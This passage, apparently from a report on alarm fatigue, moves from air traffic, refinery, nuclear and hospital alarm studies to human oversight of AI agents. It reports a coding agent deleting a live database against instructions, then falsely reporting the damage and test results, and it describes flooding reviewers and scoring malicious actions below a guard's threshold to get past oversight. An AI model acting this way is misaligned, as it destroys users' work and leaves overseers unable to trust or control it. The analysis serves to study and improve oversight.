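The strongest evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed radar tracks around 495 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. It classed 45% of the alerts as false, with a range of 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but they did not respond any later, and the study found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones. The team's conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), gives slightly different totals but reaches the same conclusion.

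*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts with recordings of what controllers said. The Federal Aviation Administration had asked for the research after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. Controllers gave no response to 62% of the alerts in centres that handle cruising aircraft and 44% in facilities nearer airports. No operational error, such as two aircraft coming closer than the rules allow, followed any of these unanswered alerts. Even so, Allendoerfer and colleagues warned that so many unnecessary alerts could desensitise controllers, and recommended making their reduction a top priority.

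These studies are good evidence that controllers do not routinely ignore true alerts, but weaker evidence about rare disasters. Allendoerfer and colleagues found no operational errors among at least 267 unanswered conflict alerts, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of about one in 90, which would matter a great deal in a national system. The two studies may not be independent, since both used five centres that handle cruising traffic and Wickens commented on the earlier team's analysis. With only five centres to compare, a modest cry-wolf effect could easily go undetected.

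The controllers' independent view of the traffic probably explains much of the result. They watch the same aircraft that the alert system monitors, so they usually respond before the alert, and an unanswered alert might mean that they had looked and found no danger. Wickens and colleagues found that when a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the system but complied less with its alerts. It is also harder to judge whether an alert is true in those cases.

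Manzey and colleagues tested this explanation in their other experiments. They used the same plant simulation and range of precision, but gave students a way to check each alert.

| Experiment | Students | Time to check an alert | Other tasks | Usual response when 10% of alerts were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No check possible | One | Ignored them |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | One | Checked them |
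| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | One | Checked them |
| 4 | 60 | About 8 seconds | Two | Ignored them |

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when students could check alerts, and it did not return when each check took nearly twice as long. It did return when students had a second competing task, at least at the lowest precision. When 30% of alerts were true, students with the extra task still checked most alerts. Controllers can therefore probably tolerate many false alerts because they have both the data and the time to use it. The laboratory results suggest they would cope less well without the time.

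The kind of false alert may also matter. In driving experiments, Lees and Lee found that random-seeming false alarms reduced drivers' trust and compliance, whereas unnecessary alarms with a visible cause did not. Controllers can likewise see the converging aircraft behind many unnecessary conflict alerts. An alert with a visible cause shows the operator that the detector responds to the right things, while a random one suggests that it is broken. This explanation fits the air traffic results, but it is less certain than the one based on access to the data, because Wickens and his colleagues did not set out to compare the two kinds of alert.

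The American alerts were also far more precise than those in many other settings. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from a West African control system over 11 months, about one a day, and experts judged 313 of them false. The American finding comes from centres where roughly half of the alerts were true, so it does not show how controllers would behave in the West African system.

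### Weariness, distrust and divided attention

People may leave an alert unanswered because they are tired and need rest, because they have learned to distrust the alerts, or because they have sensibly decided to use their time elsewhere. The phrase "alarm fatigue" suggests the first cause, but managers need to know which one they are dealing with because the remedies differ.

Fatigue grows during a shift and lessens with rest. Mackworth's volunteers got worse at detecting signals within half an hour, although the signals came just as often. Shorter watches, breaks and job rotation should help with fatigue, but they won't make the alerts more believable. If reviewers ignore as many alerts at the start of a shift as at the end, fatigue is probably not the main cause.

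Distrust comes from experience with a particular system, so it should persist after a holiday. It may also be accurate, because a reviewer who assumes that any one alert is probably false will usually be right. Telling such reviewers to trust the system more would make their beliefs less accurate. A better remedy is to make the alerts more precise, or at least to tell reviewers when an alert they dismissed turned out to be true. Breznitz devoted a chapter of *Cry Wolf* to attempts to restore credibility by explaining why false alarms had occurred. Such an explanation is more likely to work if someone has since fixed the cause.

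Third, people may have weighed the alternatives and decided that the alert is not worth their time. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a correct decision earned two points, and a miss or a false response lost two. At a precision of 0.1, a student who ignored every alert therefore earned the most from the alerts and had more time for the other task, which also earned points. The students had learned the true odds before the blocks that counted, and each block lasted only about 13 minutes. Their behaviour looks much more like a reasonable response to the scoring rules than like exhaustion.

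In the second experiment, however, students checked alerts even when doing so reduced their total pay. At a precision of 0.1, checking an alert instead of ignoring it raised a student's expected earnings on that alert by 0.4 points, from 1.6 to 2. But the check took about eight seconds, and students who ignored most alerts earned a little over one point on the other task in that time. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may regard a miss as worse than a false response even when the penalties are equal, perhaps partly because the students were playing the part of chemical plant operators. People who care about the consequences will thus do some checking without being paid for it, until the workload makes it too hard.

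If the problem is how people divide their time, the remedy is to change their other duties or what they are rewarded for. For the company in the million-action example, reading an alert costs $3 and saves about $74 on average, if a harmful action does $78,000 of damage and a reviewer who reads the alert always prevents it. The company therefore benefits from having every alert read. But a reviewer whom managers judge on the number of cases closed gains nothing from reading carefully and may reasonably skim, and a reminder to be vigilant would not change that incentive.

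Manzey and colleagues recommend giving operators binding orders to respond to every alert when they cannot check alerts and a miss would be disastrous. Airliner crews already follow such orders when a system warns them of an imminent collision with another aircraft. This can work only if the response causes so little disruption that it can be repeated many times, as a climb or descent can. A company could not shut down all its AI agents 10,000 times a day.

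None of these remedies directly addresses the low-prevalence effect. A rested reviewer who trusts the system and has plenty of time may still overlook danger after a thousand harmless cases. Reviewers need to see a higher proportion of true cases, either because an earlier filter has removed many harmless ones or because someone has inserted known examples for practice.

### People who supervise AI agents

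Many AI agents ask their user for permission before they take certain actions. These requests are alerts that something may need the user's attention, and their precision is low if nearly all the requested actions are harmless. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which users who repeatedly approve requests stop paying close attention to them. They connect this to automation bias and complacency, and argue that prolonged use of agents also weakens the skills that supervision requires.

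When a student ignored an alarm in the plant simulation, the container passed and the work went on, but when a user ignores a permission request, the agent stops and waits. The easiest way to clear the request is to approve it, so the equivalent of an ignored alarm is an approval given without thought. This is harder to spot afterwards because the record shows that a person gave permission.

Checking, which protected Manzey's students, is also harder with agents. The students needed eight or 14 seconds, and the data they consulted always gave the correct answer. Mitchell and colleagues write that someone supervising an agent may have to follow its plan, tool use, exchanges with other software and long written reasoning, all produced faster than a person can read. They also cite research showing that agents can give reasons that did not drive their actions, or write reports that conceal failures.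 An air traffic controller can check an alert against the radar picture, but a user who checks an agent's request against the agent's own explanation has no independent evidence.

People develop shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and others in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and probably work in most cases, but they fail in the dangerous ones, when the agent departs from its plan or the tests do not cover the fault. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if companies use people's responses to train later models, careless approvals could reinforce behaviour that careful supervisors would have rejected.

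Their paper is an argument based on other people's research, and part of its evidence is developers' own accounts of boredom and inattention. It does not measure how many harmful requests users approve, or how that number changes with the share of requests that are harmful. The older experiments suggest what to expect, but their participants were mostly students who spent an hour or two with a simulated plant or aircraft and saw far more true alerts than a user of AI agents is likely to see. In the lowest-precision condition of Manzey's experiments, a student saw about 42 alerts per 100 containers, of which about four were true. A supervisor whose alerts have a precision of 0.1% would have to read about 4,000 alerts to see four true ones.

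People respond well to poor alerts when they can check them quickly against independent evidence and have time to do so. This finding is the most likely to carry over to other settings, since it held across a wide range of alert precision in the laboratory and is consistent with the behaviour of working controllers. The specific percentages, including the 70% crossover and the 30% miss rate, are much less likely to carry over. An organisation can measure its own percentages by adding harmless test cases that look dangerous to its reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they stop.

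## When alerts outnumber the people who review them

The time reviewers have to check alerts depends on how fast alerts arrive and how long each check takes. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, relates both to how long an alert will wait.

### Waiting times near capacity

Suppose alerts arrive at an average rate of λ an hour and a reviewer can handle μ an hour. In the simplest model, alerts arrive at random moments, review times vary randomly around an average, and a single reviewer takes the alerts in order. The average time before the reviewer opens an alert is then

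Average wait = λ / [μ × (μ − λ)]

A reviewer who needs three minutes per alert can handle 20 an hour.

| Alerts an hour | Share of time busy | Average wait | Average number waiting | Alerts that wait over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes | 0.5 | Almost none |
| 15 | 75% | 9 minutes | 2 | 0.5% |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes | 8 | 12% |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes | 18 | 35% |
| 19.5 | 97.5% | 117 minutes | 38 | 59% |

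Going from 18 alerts an hour to 19 doubles the wait, even though the reviewer still has time to spare. This happens because alerts come in bunches, and a reviewer who is idle during a lull cannot save that time for the next bunch. At 19 alerts an hour, the reviewer has only three spare minutes an hour, so a bunch takes many hours to clear. If a danger causes harm within an hour, the reviewer will open about a third of the true warnings too late, even if they judge every alert correctly.

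The waits would be half as long if every review took exactly three minutes. But one fault can set off many alerts, so real alerts cluster more than those in the model, and this clustering makes waits longer.

Permission requests from AI agents queue differently, because an agent waiting for an answer can't send another request. Suppose one person supervises ten agents and needs three minutes to check each request, and each agent works for five minutes between requests. The person can answer 20 requests an hour, or two per agent, so each agent works for about ten minutes an hour and waits for the other 50. The backlog never exceeds ten requests, but the agents are idle most of the time, which gives the supervisor a strong reason to approve requests faster or stop requiring them.

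### Skimming, bulk closing and unread alerts

If 25 alerts an hour reach a reviewer who can handle 20, the backlog grows by five an hour and the waiting formula no longer applies. After eight hours there are 40 unread alerts, and a new one will wait about two hours. Even if arrivals then fell to 18 an hour, the reviewer would need about 20 more hours to clear the backlog.

Few backlogs grow like this for long, because people change how they work. A reviewer who cuts each check from three minutes to two can handle 30 alerts an hour, and if 25 arrive each hour, the average wait settles at 10 minutes. A manager who tracks only waiting times would think the problem had gone away. Other reviewers close alerts in bulk or skip the less severe ones.

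Ndichu and colleagues define two measures that help detect these habits in security teams. The uninvestigated rate is the share of alerts with no recorded decision. Decision quality degradation is how far an analyst's accuracy has fallen since the start of the shift. A team needs both, because an analyst who closes 500 alerts with one click has recorded 500 decisions, which lowers the uninvestigated rate even if the analyst investigated none of them.

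### Alarm floods

Average alarm rates are a poor guide to emergencies, when a single fault can trigger hundreds of alarms within minutes. Engineers call this an alarm flood.

On July 24, 1994, a severe electrical storm disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes what followed. Staff shut down all but one unit of the cracking plant. That unit's pumps kept pushing flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid overflowed through the pressure relief system into the flare line, where a pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, roughly five hours after the storm first disrupted the plant.

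The Health and Safety Executive's full investigation report, published in 1997, recorded that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm had taken an operator only 30 seconds, then even working without pause the two of them could have dealt with just 44, leaving 231 untouched.

Fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion. HSE lists the excessive alarms as one of several failures, along with poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and screens that gave no overview of the process. The operators also had several hours to shut the unit down before the final flood of alarms.

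A similar flood of alarms occurred in March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, when a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that more than 100 alarms went off in its early stages. The operators had no way of suppressing the unimportant ones. Burns and Roe, an engineering firm that worked on the plant's design, had recognised the danger of too many alarms, but nobody had resolved it. One operator told the investigators, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." A shift supervisor said that at least 52 alarms were always lit in the control room even before the accident.

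The station's computer also printed a record of each alarm. According to the President's Commission, the printer ran more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed, losing valuable information. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), a group that campaigns against nuclear power, says an operator lost almost all the data from a 90-minute period by dumping the alarm logs to clear the backlog.

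An operator reading that printout saw the plant as it had been more than an hour earlier. When alarms arrive faster than a printer or a person can process them, some will be late whatever order they are handled in. Printing the newest alarms first would have shown the plant's current state but delayed the record of how the trouble began, perhaps indefinitely. Deleting the backlog also brings the printout up to date, but it destroys that record.

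### How many alarms an operator can handle

Industrial bodies later published limits on alarm load. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry group, issued its guide EEMUA 191 in 1999. The International Society of Automation published the standard ISA-18.2 in 2009, and the International Electrotechnical Commission based its 2014 standard, IEC 62682, on ISA-18.2.

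| Guidance | Situation | Benchmark for one operator |
|---|---|---|
| EEMUA 191 | Normal running | Fewer than 1 alarm in 10 minutes is very likely acceptable, and more than 1 a minute very likely unacceptable |
| EEMUA 191 | First 10 minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 alarms should be manageable, and more than 100 is excessive |
| ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 | Long-run average | About 6 an hour is very likely acceptable, and about 12 an hour is the most an operator can manage |
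| ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 | Alarm flood | A flood begins at 10 alarms in 10 minutes and ends when the rate falls below 5 in 10 minutes |

At Milford Haven, each operator's share was about 125 alarms in 10 minutes.

These limits mostly reflect what operators said they could cope with and what engineers thought achievable. They do not come from experiments that varied the alarm rate and counted the faults people missed. EEMUA 191 drew on field experience of the kind reported in Bransby and Jenkinson's 1998 survey of alarm systems and their operators, which the British safety regulator funded.

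The limits also depend on how long an alarm takes to handle. At three minutes each, six alarms an hour take up 30% of an operator's time, and each alarm waits about a minute on average. If a security alert takes 20 minutes to investigate, six an hour would keep two people busy without a break. An organisation that borrows the industrial figure should first measure its own review times.

Many hospital wards exceed these limits in ordinary use. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units at one Californian hospital for 31 days in March 2013. The monitors produced about 2.5 million alarms. Most appeared only on a screen or in the record, but the audible ones averaged 187 per bed per day. A nurse looking after two patients would hear almost 16 an hour while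 treating them, which is above the maximum manageable rate under ISA-18.2.

The researchers examined 12,671 of the alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. That share may not apply to the other kinds of alarm among the 2.5 million. The data are also more than 13 years old and come from a single hospital, so a ward that has since changed its monitor settings could have far fewer alarms.

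### A model of a reviewer who tires

The waiting formula assumes that a reviewer works equally well however long the queue is. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops this assumption in a simulation of a person who approves the actions of an AI coding agent. A program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead automatically, and the guard escalates the rest to the reviewer.

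Turan labelled 125 actions, such as installing a software package or deploying code to a test server. He marked 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and deliberately included many ambiguous or disguised cases. Simple rules scored the clear cases, and a language model scored the others.

He first assumed a perfect reviewer. He set a penalty of 1 for a needless escalation, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that the guard should have blocked. Under these penalties, the policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything.

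Then he made the reviewer tire. After ℓ reviews, the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)]

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Each further review then reduces the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches 20% after 65 reviews and stays there. Turan varied the guard's threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, whether the guard had allowed them or the tired reviewer had approved them.

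| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the guard escalated everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety therefore peaked below full escalation at all three capacities. The formula shows why. One more escalation gives the reviewer a chance to catch that action but makes every later review slightly less reliable. If the actions arrive in random order, the extra escalation helps only if, approximately,

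p / d > 1 − r_last / r_average

Here p is the probability that the extra action is dangerous, d is the share of dangerous actions among those already escalated, and r_last and r_average are the reviewer's reliability on the last review and on average. If the reviewer has a capacity of 25 and does 80 reviews, r_last is 0.2 and r_average is about 0.65, so the next action is worth escalating only if it is at least 70% as likely to be dangerous as the average action in the queue. If the reviewer is still fresh, the right-hand side is zero, so escalating any action that might be dangerous helps.

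The inequality also implies that the peak disappears if the guard cannot tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. In that case p equals d, and the safest policy is to escalate everything. Limiting escalation makes sense only if the guard can pick out actions that are less likely to be dangerous.

Turan acknowledges that the peak follows directly from his assumption that reviewers tire. No people took part in the study, and he chose the formula's numbers without fitting them to human data. The formula also has no term for rest. The qualitative result, that needless reviews can use up attention needed for important ones, is plausible and fits the older experiments on competing tasks.

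The percentages are of little use in other settings. Two-thirds of the actions Turan tested were dangerous, so escalating 64% of them was roughly proportionate. For the company whose agents take a million actions a day, 10 of them harmful, the same rate would mean 640,000 reviews a day. The labels also reflect only Turan's judgment. When he had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, their majority verdict matched his label only 74% of the time.

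### What users of coding agents approve

Measurements of real users suggest that Turan's fresh reviewer is far better than real ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of requests by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to run a command or change a file. Its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

Careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which shows they read some of what it asks them to approve. But people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, such as disliking the proposed design, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

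The same announcement describes a more informative experiment, in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

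The decline is in the direction Turan's model predicts. But even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command, so fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the failure. If every tester had done as well as those who faced the command early, the share who did not approve it would have risen from 13.6% to only about 17%. The testers may have formed the habit of approving requests long before the study, or they may have expected no danger because they had seen none.

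The testers also had less to lose than real users because they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. The announcement omits how many testers were behind the early and late rates and whether those with long sessions differed from the others. It also promotes auto mode, a program that reviews actions in the user's place and that blocked 89% of the same commands. Independent researchers would need to repeat the study with people working on their own code before anyone could treat 13.6% as typical.

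Many users have turned off some or all permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the checks. The 97% approval rate covers only the requests that users still see, so it understates how much agents do without anyone looking. Users who turn requests off may be making a reasonable choice about their time.

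### Whether more reviewers would help

An overloaded organisation can cut delays sharply by hiring more reviewers. If a second person joins the reviewer who receives 19 alerts an hour, and both take alerts from the same queue, the average wait falls from 57 minutes to less than one. Many organisations with long backlogs probably need only slightly more capacity to eliminate most of the waiting.

Extra reviewers also help if the problem is fatigue. In Turan's model, five reviewers with a capacity of 25 each could share the 125 actions equally and catch every dangerous one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who supervise AI agents before their attention declines.

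However, these gains depend on how well a fresh reviewer performs. If fresh reviewers catch only 17% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, dividing the work among five of them still catches only 17%. Having two people review every command would raise this to 31% if their mistakes were independent, but it would double the work, and their mistakes may well overlap. In the experiment, the human testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands.

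Adding reviewers also leaves true alerts as rare as before. In the million-action example, reading every alert would take 63 people working eight-hour shifts, and each would see a true alert roughly once in seven shifts. They would probably still miss many of the true alerts because of the low-prevalence effect.

Alarm floods are even harder to staff for. At 30 seconds per alarm, Milford Haven would have needed about 13 operators in the last 11 minutes, most of whom would have had nothing to do on an ordinary day. They would also have got in each other's way, because the refinery's alarms came from one connected process and someone had to consider them together to find the shut valve. Security alerts from unrelated computers can go to different people.

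### Flooding a queue on purpose

An attacker who triggers many harmless alerts lowers precision and lengthens the backlog, which can delay review of the true alert until it is too late. Busy teams are especially vulnerable. In the waiting table, one extra alert an hour raises the average wait by 30 minutes for a reviewer who already receives 18 an hour, but by less than a minute for one who receives 10.

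AI agents could make such floods larger, whether or not anyone intends them, because they act much faster than people. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), examines failures including oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". A sudden surge of alerts is itself a warning, but its cause may be unclear, since a storm or a broken sensor can produce the same pattern as an attacker.

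Turan simulated a deliberate flood of harmless actions with the same tiring reviewer. The reviewer stayed reliable for longer when the guard escalated 26% of routine actions than when it escalated 88%, but enough harmless actions eventually wore the reviewer down in both cases. The attack never succeeded while the reviewer was fresh, so the simulation appears to assume that the guard always escalates the malicious action. A guard that escalates fewer routine actions uses a higher threshold, and an attacker who knows this could try to make the malicious action score below it.

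## How warnings lose their meaning on the way

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can misjudge an alert if the message has lost the information that made the event alarming. Noise can drown out an alarm, and a standard format can make a disaster look minor. Software that condenses alerts, or a colleague who passes them on, may leave out the one important detail. The organisation's records will still show that these alerts arrived, so the loss is easy to mistake for carelessness by the recipient.

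### Alarms that other sounds hide

The inner ear separates sounds by frequency, much like a row of overlapping filters, and noise hides a tone mainly when it falls within the same filter as the tone. The lowest level at which a listener can just hear a sound against a particular background is its masked threshold. For a steady tone in steady noise this is roughly

Masked threshold = N + 10 × log₁₀(B)

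where N is the noise level, in decibels, within each 1 Hz of the spectrum, and B is the width of the filter in hertz. For a tone at 1,000 Hz, B is about 130 Hz.

Suppose an engine makes 80 dB of noise, spread evenly from 0 to 5,000 Hz. That comes to 43 dB in each 1 Hz band, so people can hear a 1,000 Hz tone once it reaches about 64 dB, well below the total noise level. If a fan then adds an 80 dB hum close to 1,000 Hz, the tone must reach about 80 dB to be heard, and people can no longer hear a 75 dB alarm at that frequency. The total noise rises by only 3 dB, so someone who measured only the total would see little reason to worry.

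In 1982 the psychologist Roy Patterson wrote guidelines on aircraft warning sounds for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority. He recommended that a warning's main components be at least 15 dB above the masked threshold (the quietest level audible over background noise), so that a crew can hardly miss them, but no more than about 25 dB above it, because very loud warnings startle people and stop them from talking to each other. With engine noise alone, this range is 79 to 89 dB. Patterson also advised giving each warning a distinctive rhythm and at least four frequencies, so that if noise covers one, others will probably still be audible.

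Hospital alarms can drown each other out. Momtahan, Hétu and Tansley (1993) recorded 26 alarms in the operating rooms and 23 in the intensive care unit of a Canadian teaching hospital, and calculated how loud each had to be to be heard over other sounds. Several alarms could hide others in the same area, and a surgical saw or drill could hide many of the operating room alarms. A technician who tests one device at a time in a quiet room would not discover this. Turning up a hidden alarm may not solve the problem either, because it makes the other alarms harder to hear.

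### Alerts that all look the same

Momtahan and her colleagues also played the recordings to staff, who often could not identify alarms they could hear clearly. On average, the groups of operating-room staff recognised between 10 and 15 of their 26 alarms, and the intensive care nurses between 9 and 14 of their 23. The study is more than 30 years old and covers one hospital. Written alerts can be just as hard to tell apart.

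A program that checks drug doses raises an alert when an order exceeds a maximum, so it has the numbers to calculate the excess. But if every alert has the same format and the excess doesn't stand out, the reader in practice learns only that the dose is too high.

In 2013 a hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy about 38 times his correct dose of Septra, a common antibiotic. Robert Wachter, a senior doctor there, interviewed the staff involved for a book and described the case in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015). The boy normally took one 160 mg pill twice a day. The prescribing doctor entered the dose while the ordering software was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight instead of milligrams. The boy weighed a little under 39 kg, so the order came to about 6,160 mg, or 38.5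 pills.

The software alerted the doctor and the pharmacist, and each overrode the alert. In *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, Seegert (2015) reports from a talk by Wachter that the system did not distinguish serious errors from minor ones, and that staff often overrode alerts because so many were inconsequential. They also saw the number they expected, 160, and missed the wrong unit beside it. The boy had a seizure and spent about an extra week in intensive care, but survived.

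Wachter put the volume of alerts at two million a month in *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author of Digital Doctor* (Perna, 2015). WHYY's *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine* quotes him as saying that doctors received 30,000 to 40,000 medication alerts a month and that intensive care monitors produced 2.5 million. The medication alerts are the relevant ones for this case because the overdose warning competed with them for the doctor's attention.

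Displaying the size of the excess could have helped even without better detection. Suppose a dose-checking program raises 10,000 alerts a month, 20 of them for dangerous orders. If all the alerts look alike, their precision is 0.2%. Now suppose 20 of the 10,000 alerts are for more than ten times the maximum dose, and 10 of those 20 orders are dangerous. Shown separately, those 20 alerts have a precision of 50%, and a pharmacist could reasonably stop work for each one. The other 10 dangerous orders would remain hidden among the remaining 9,980 alerts, so displaying the size helps only with doses far above the maximum.

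No one can be sure that a more prominent warning would have stopped the doctor or the pharmacist. The accounts come from people looking back on a mistake, and if the hospital had made many other alerts prominent too, staff might have learned to override those as well.

### "Malfunction 54"

A warning's wording can be as uninformative as its layout. Leveson's *Medical Devices* recounts how the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *The Operator Interface* describes how some of its error messages consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual did not mention the codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explanation.

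In March 1986, a Therac-25 operator in Tyler, Texas, selected X-rays by mistake and used the cursor keys to change the setting to electrons. The machine started the treatment, then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, report that a sheet attached to the machine listed this code as a "dose input 2" error. A technician from the manufacturer later testified that the phrase meant the dose was either too high or too low.

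The display made the operator more likely to misread the warning. It showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units of radiation she had requested, although he had received an enormous overdose. Very intense radiation can saturate the machine's sensors, and the software had no message to tell the operator when this happened. The machine also classed the error as a "treatment pause", the less serious of its two kinds of shutdown, which let the operator continue by pressing a single key. She did, the machine fired again, and the patient died five months later.

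Her response was normal for this machine. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that malfunction messages were common and that she had become insensitive to them. She had also learned in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, which staff attributed to underdoses. These accounts don't show that code 54 itself was common, but staff were used to messages about low doses, and the overdose produced what looked like one.

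A clearer message would have come too late to prevent the first burst of radiation, but it might have prevented the second and kept the machine out of use afterwards. Engineers could not reproduce the error, and the clinic resumed treatment. Three weeks after the accident, the same machine gave another patient a fatal overdose, again with "Malfunction 54" on the screen.

### What software drops when it condenses alerts

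Organisations with too many alerts usually condense them before anyone reads them. One method is deduplication, in which software merges alerts that match on certain fields, such as the rule that fired and the computer involved. This saves reviewers from investigating the same fault repeatedly. But suppose an AI agent tries 40 different routes to a password file in an hour. If the software keeps only the first alert, the reviewer could take it for a slip. If the software adds a count, the reviewer can see that the agent kept trying, but might still think it was stuck in a loop. Only the list of routes shows that the agent is searching for a way in. And if the reviewer has already closed the first alert as harmless, the software may add the other 39 to the closed case.

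Severity mapping translates one system's ratings into another's. A monitor might score actions from 0 to 100, while the security team's software has five levels and the paging system has only "urgent" and "not urgent". Alerts scored 81 and 99 may then both arrive as "urgent", while one scored 79 is held until morning. Mapping by type of fault can lose even more information, because someone chooses the rating long before the event. The Washington Metro's "minor" track-circuit alerts and the Therac-25's "treatment pause" both had ratings like this, which did not depend on what was happening at the time.

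Dashboards lose information by averaging. If 19 agents have no blocked actions today and one has 40, the average is two per agent, which looks harmless. A panel that shows the percentage of actions that caused no harm would read 99.999% on a day with 10 harmful actions in a million, and 100% if it rounds to one decimal place.

The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that once a step removes information about an event, no later step can recover it unless that step can go back to the original data. Even a skilled reviewer at the end of the chain therefore can't make up for a crude mapping at the start without access to the earlier record and some reason to open it.

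Written summaries pose a harder problem because they read as if they were complete. A summariser has to choose what is representative, which a rare danger by definition is not. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries written by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most models stated the results more broadly than the originals had, even when asked to be accurate. The odds of containing a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for human-written ones. Scientific papers differ from activity logs, but the qualifications the models dropped are the kind of detail that often makes an event alarming.

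### When an AI agent reports on itself

An AI agent that finishes a task usually writes its own account of the work. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database despite instructions to change nothing. The agent wrote that he could not restore the data, but he found that he could. He also said it had hidden faults with invented data and reported false results for software tests. This is one user's account of one project, so it shows that an agent's reports can be badly wrong but not how often they are.

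Better evidence shows how little a claim of completion means. Jarmak describes 1,750 attempts by four models at 50 programming tasks. One model submitted finished work every time, but an independent check found that it had solved only 44% of the tasks. Someone who read only the submissions could not have told which tasks it had solved. These figures don't establish that the model concealed anything, because it may have had no sign that its work was wrong. To measure concealment, researchers would need to compare each final report with the errors recorded in the same run's log.

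Reviewers of AI-written code often see a "diff", a summary that lists the changed lines. Jarmak points out that the tests can pass and the diff can look tidy even though the reviewer hasn't seen the riskiest decisions. For example, a diff might show that an agent added a line to skip a security check, but not that the check had failed three times beforehand. A reviewer can therefore appear ineffective when the interface didn't show them the evidence they needed. Few studies have directly measured how many such problems people miss when they read only the summary.

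### Detail against brevity

Sending reviewers the full log would avoid these omissions, but the log would take longer to read. If 14 alerts an hour reach a reviewer who spends three minutes on each, the queueing formula gives an average wait of 7 minutes. One more minute of reading per alert raises the wait to 56 minutes. When the danger is urgent, that delay could do more harm than the missing detail.

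Longer messages may not contain more information. In an interview with Sehgal, Wachter complained that many electronic patient notes are full of gibberish because doctors copy and paste earlier text. He also said that requirements for billing, quality measurement and legal protection had piled up until the note was overloaded. Each addition probably seemed useful to whoever requested it, but together they make the important sentence harder to find.

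The conflict is weaker when designers know which detail matters. An alert reading "38.5 pills; usual dose 1" takes a couple of seconds to read and would have shown the UCSF pharmacist most of what was wrong. For a new kind of danger, nobody can know in advance which detail will matter, so it helps to keep the full record along with the short message. Jarmak recommends that systems keep an unalterable original and build condensed versions from it. If software overwrites the original with a summary, nobody can recover what the summary left out.

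### Losses at each hand-off

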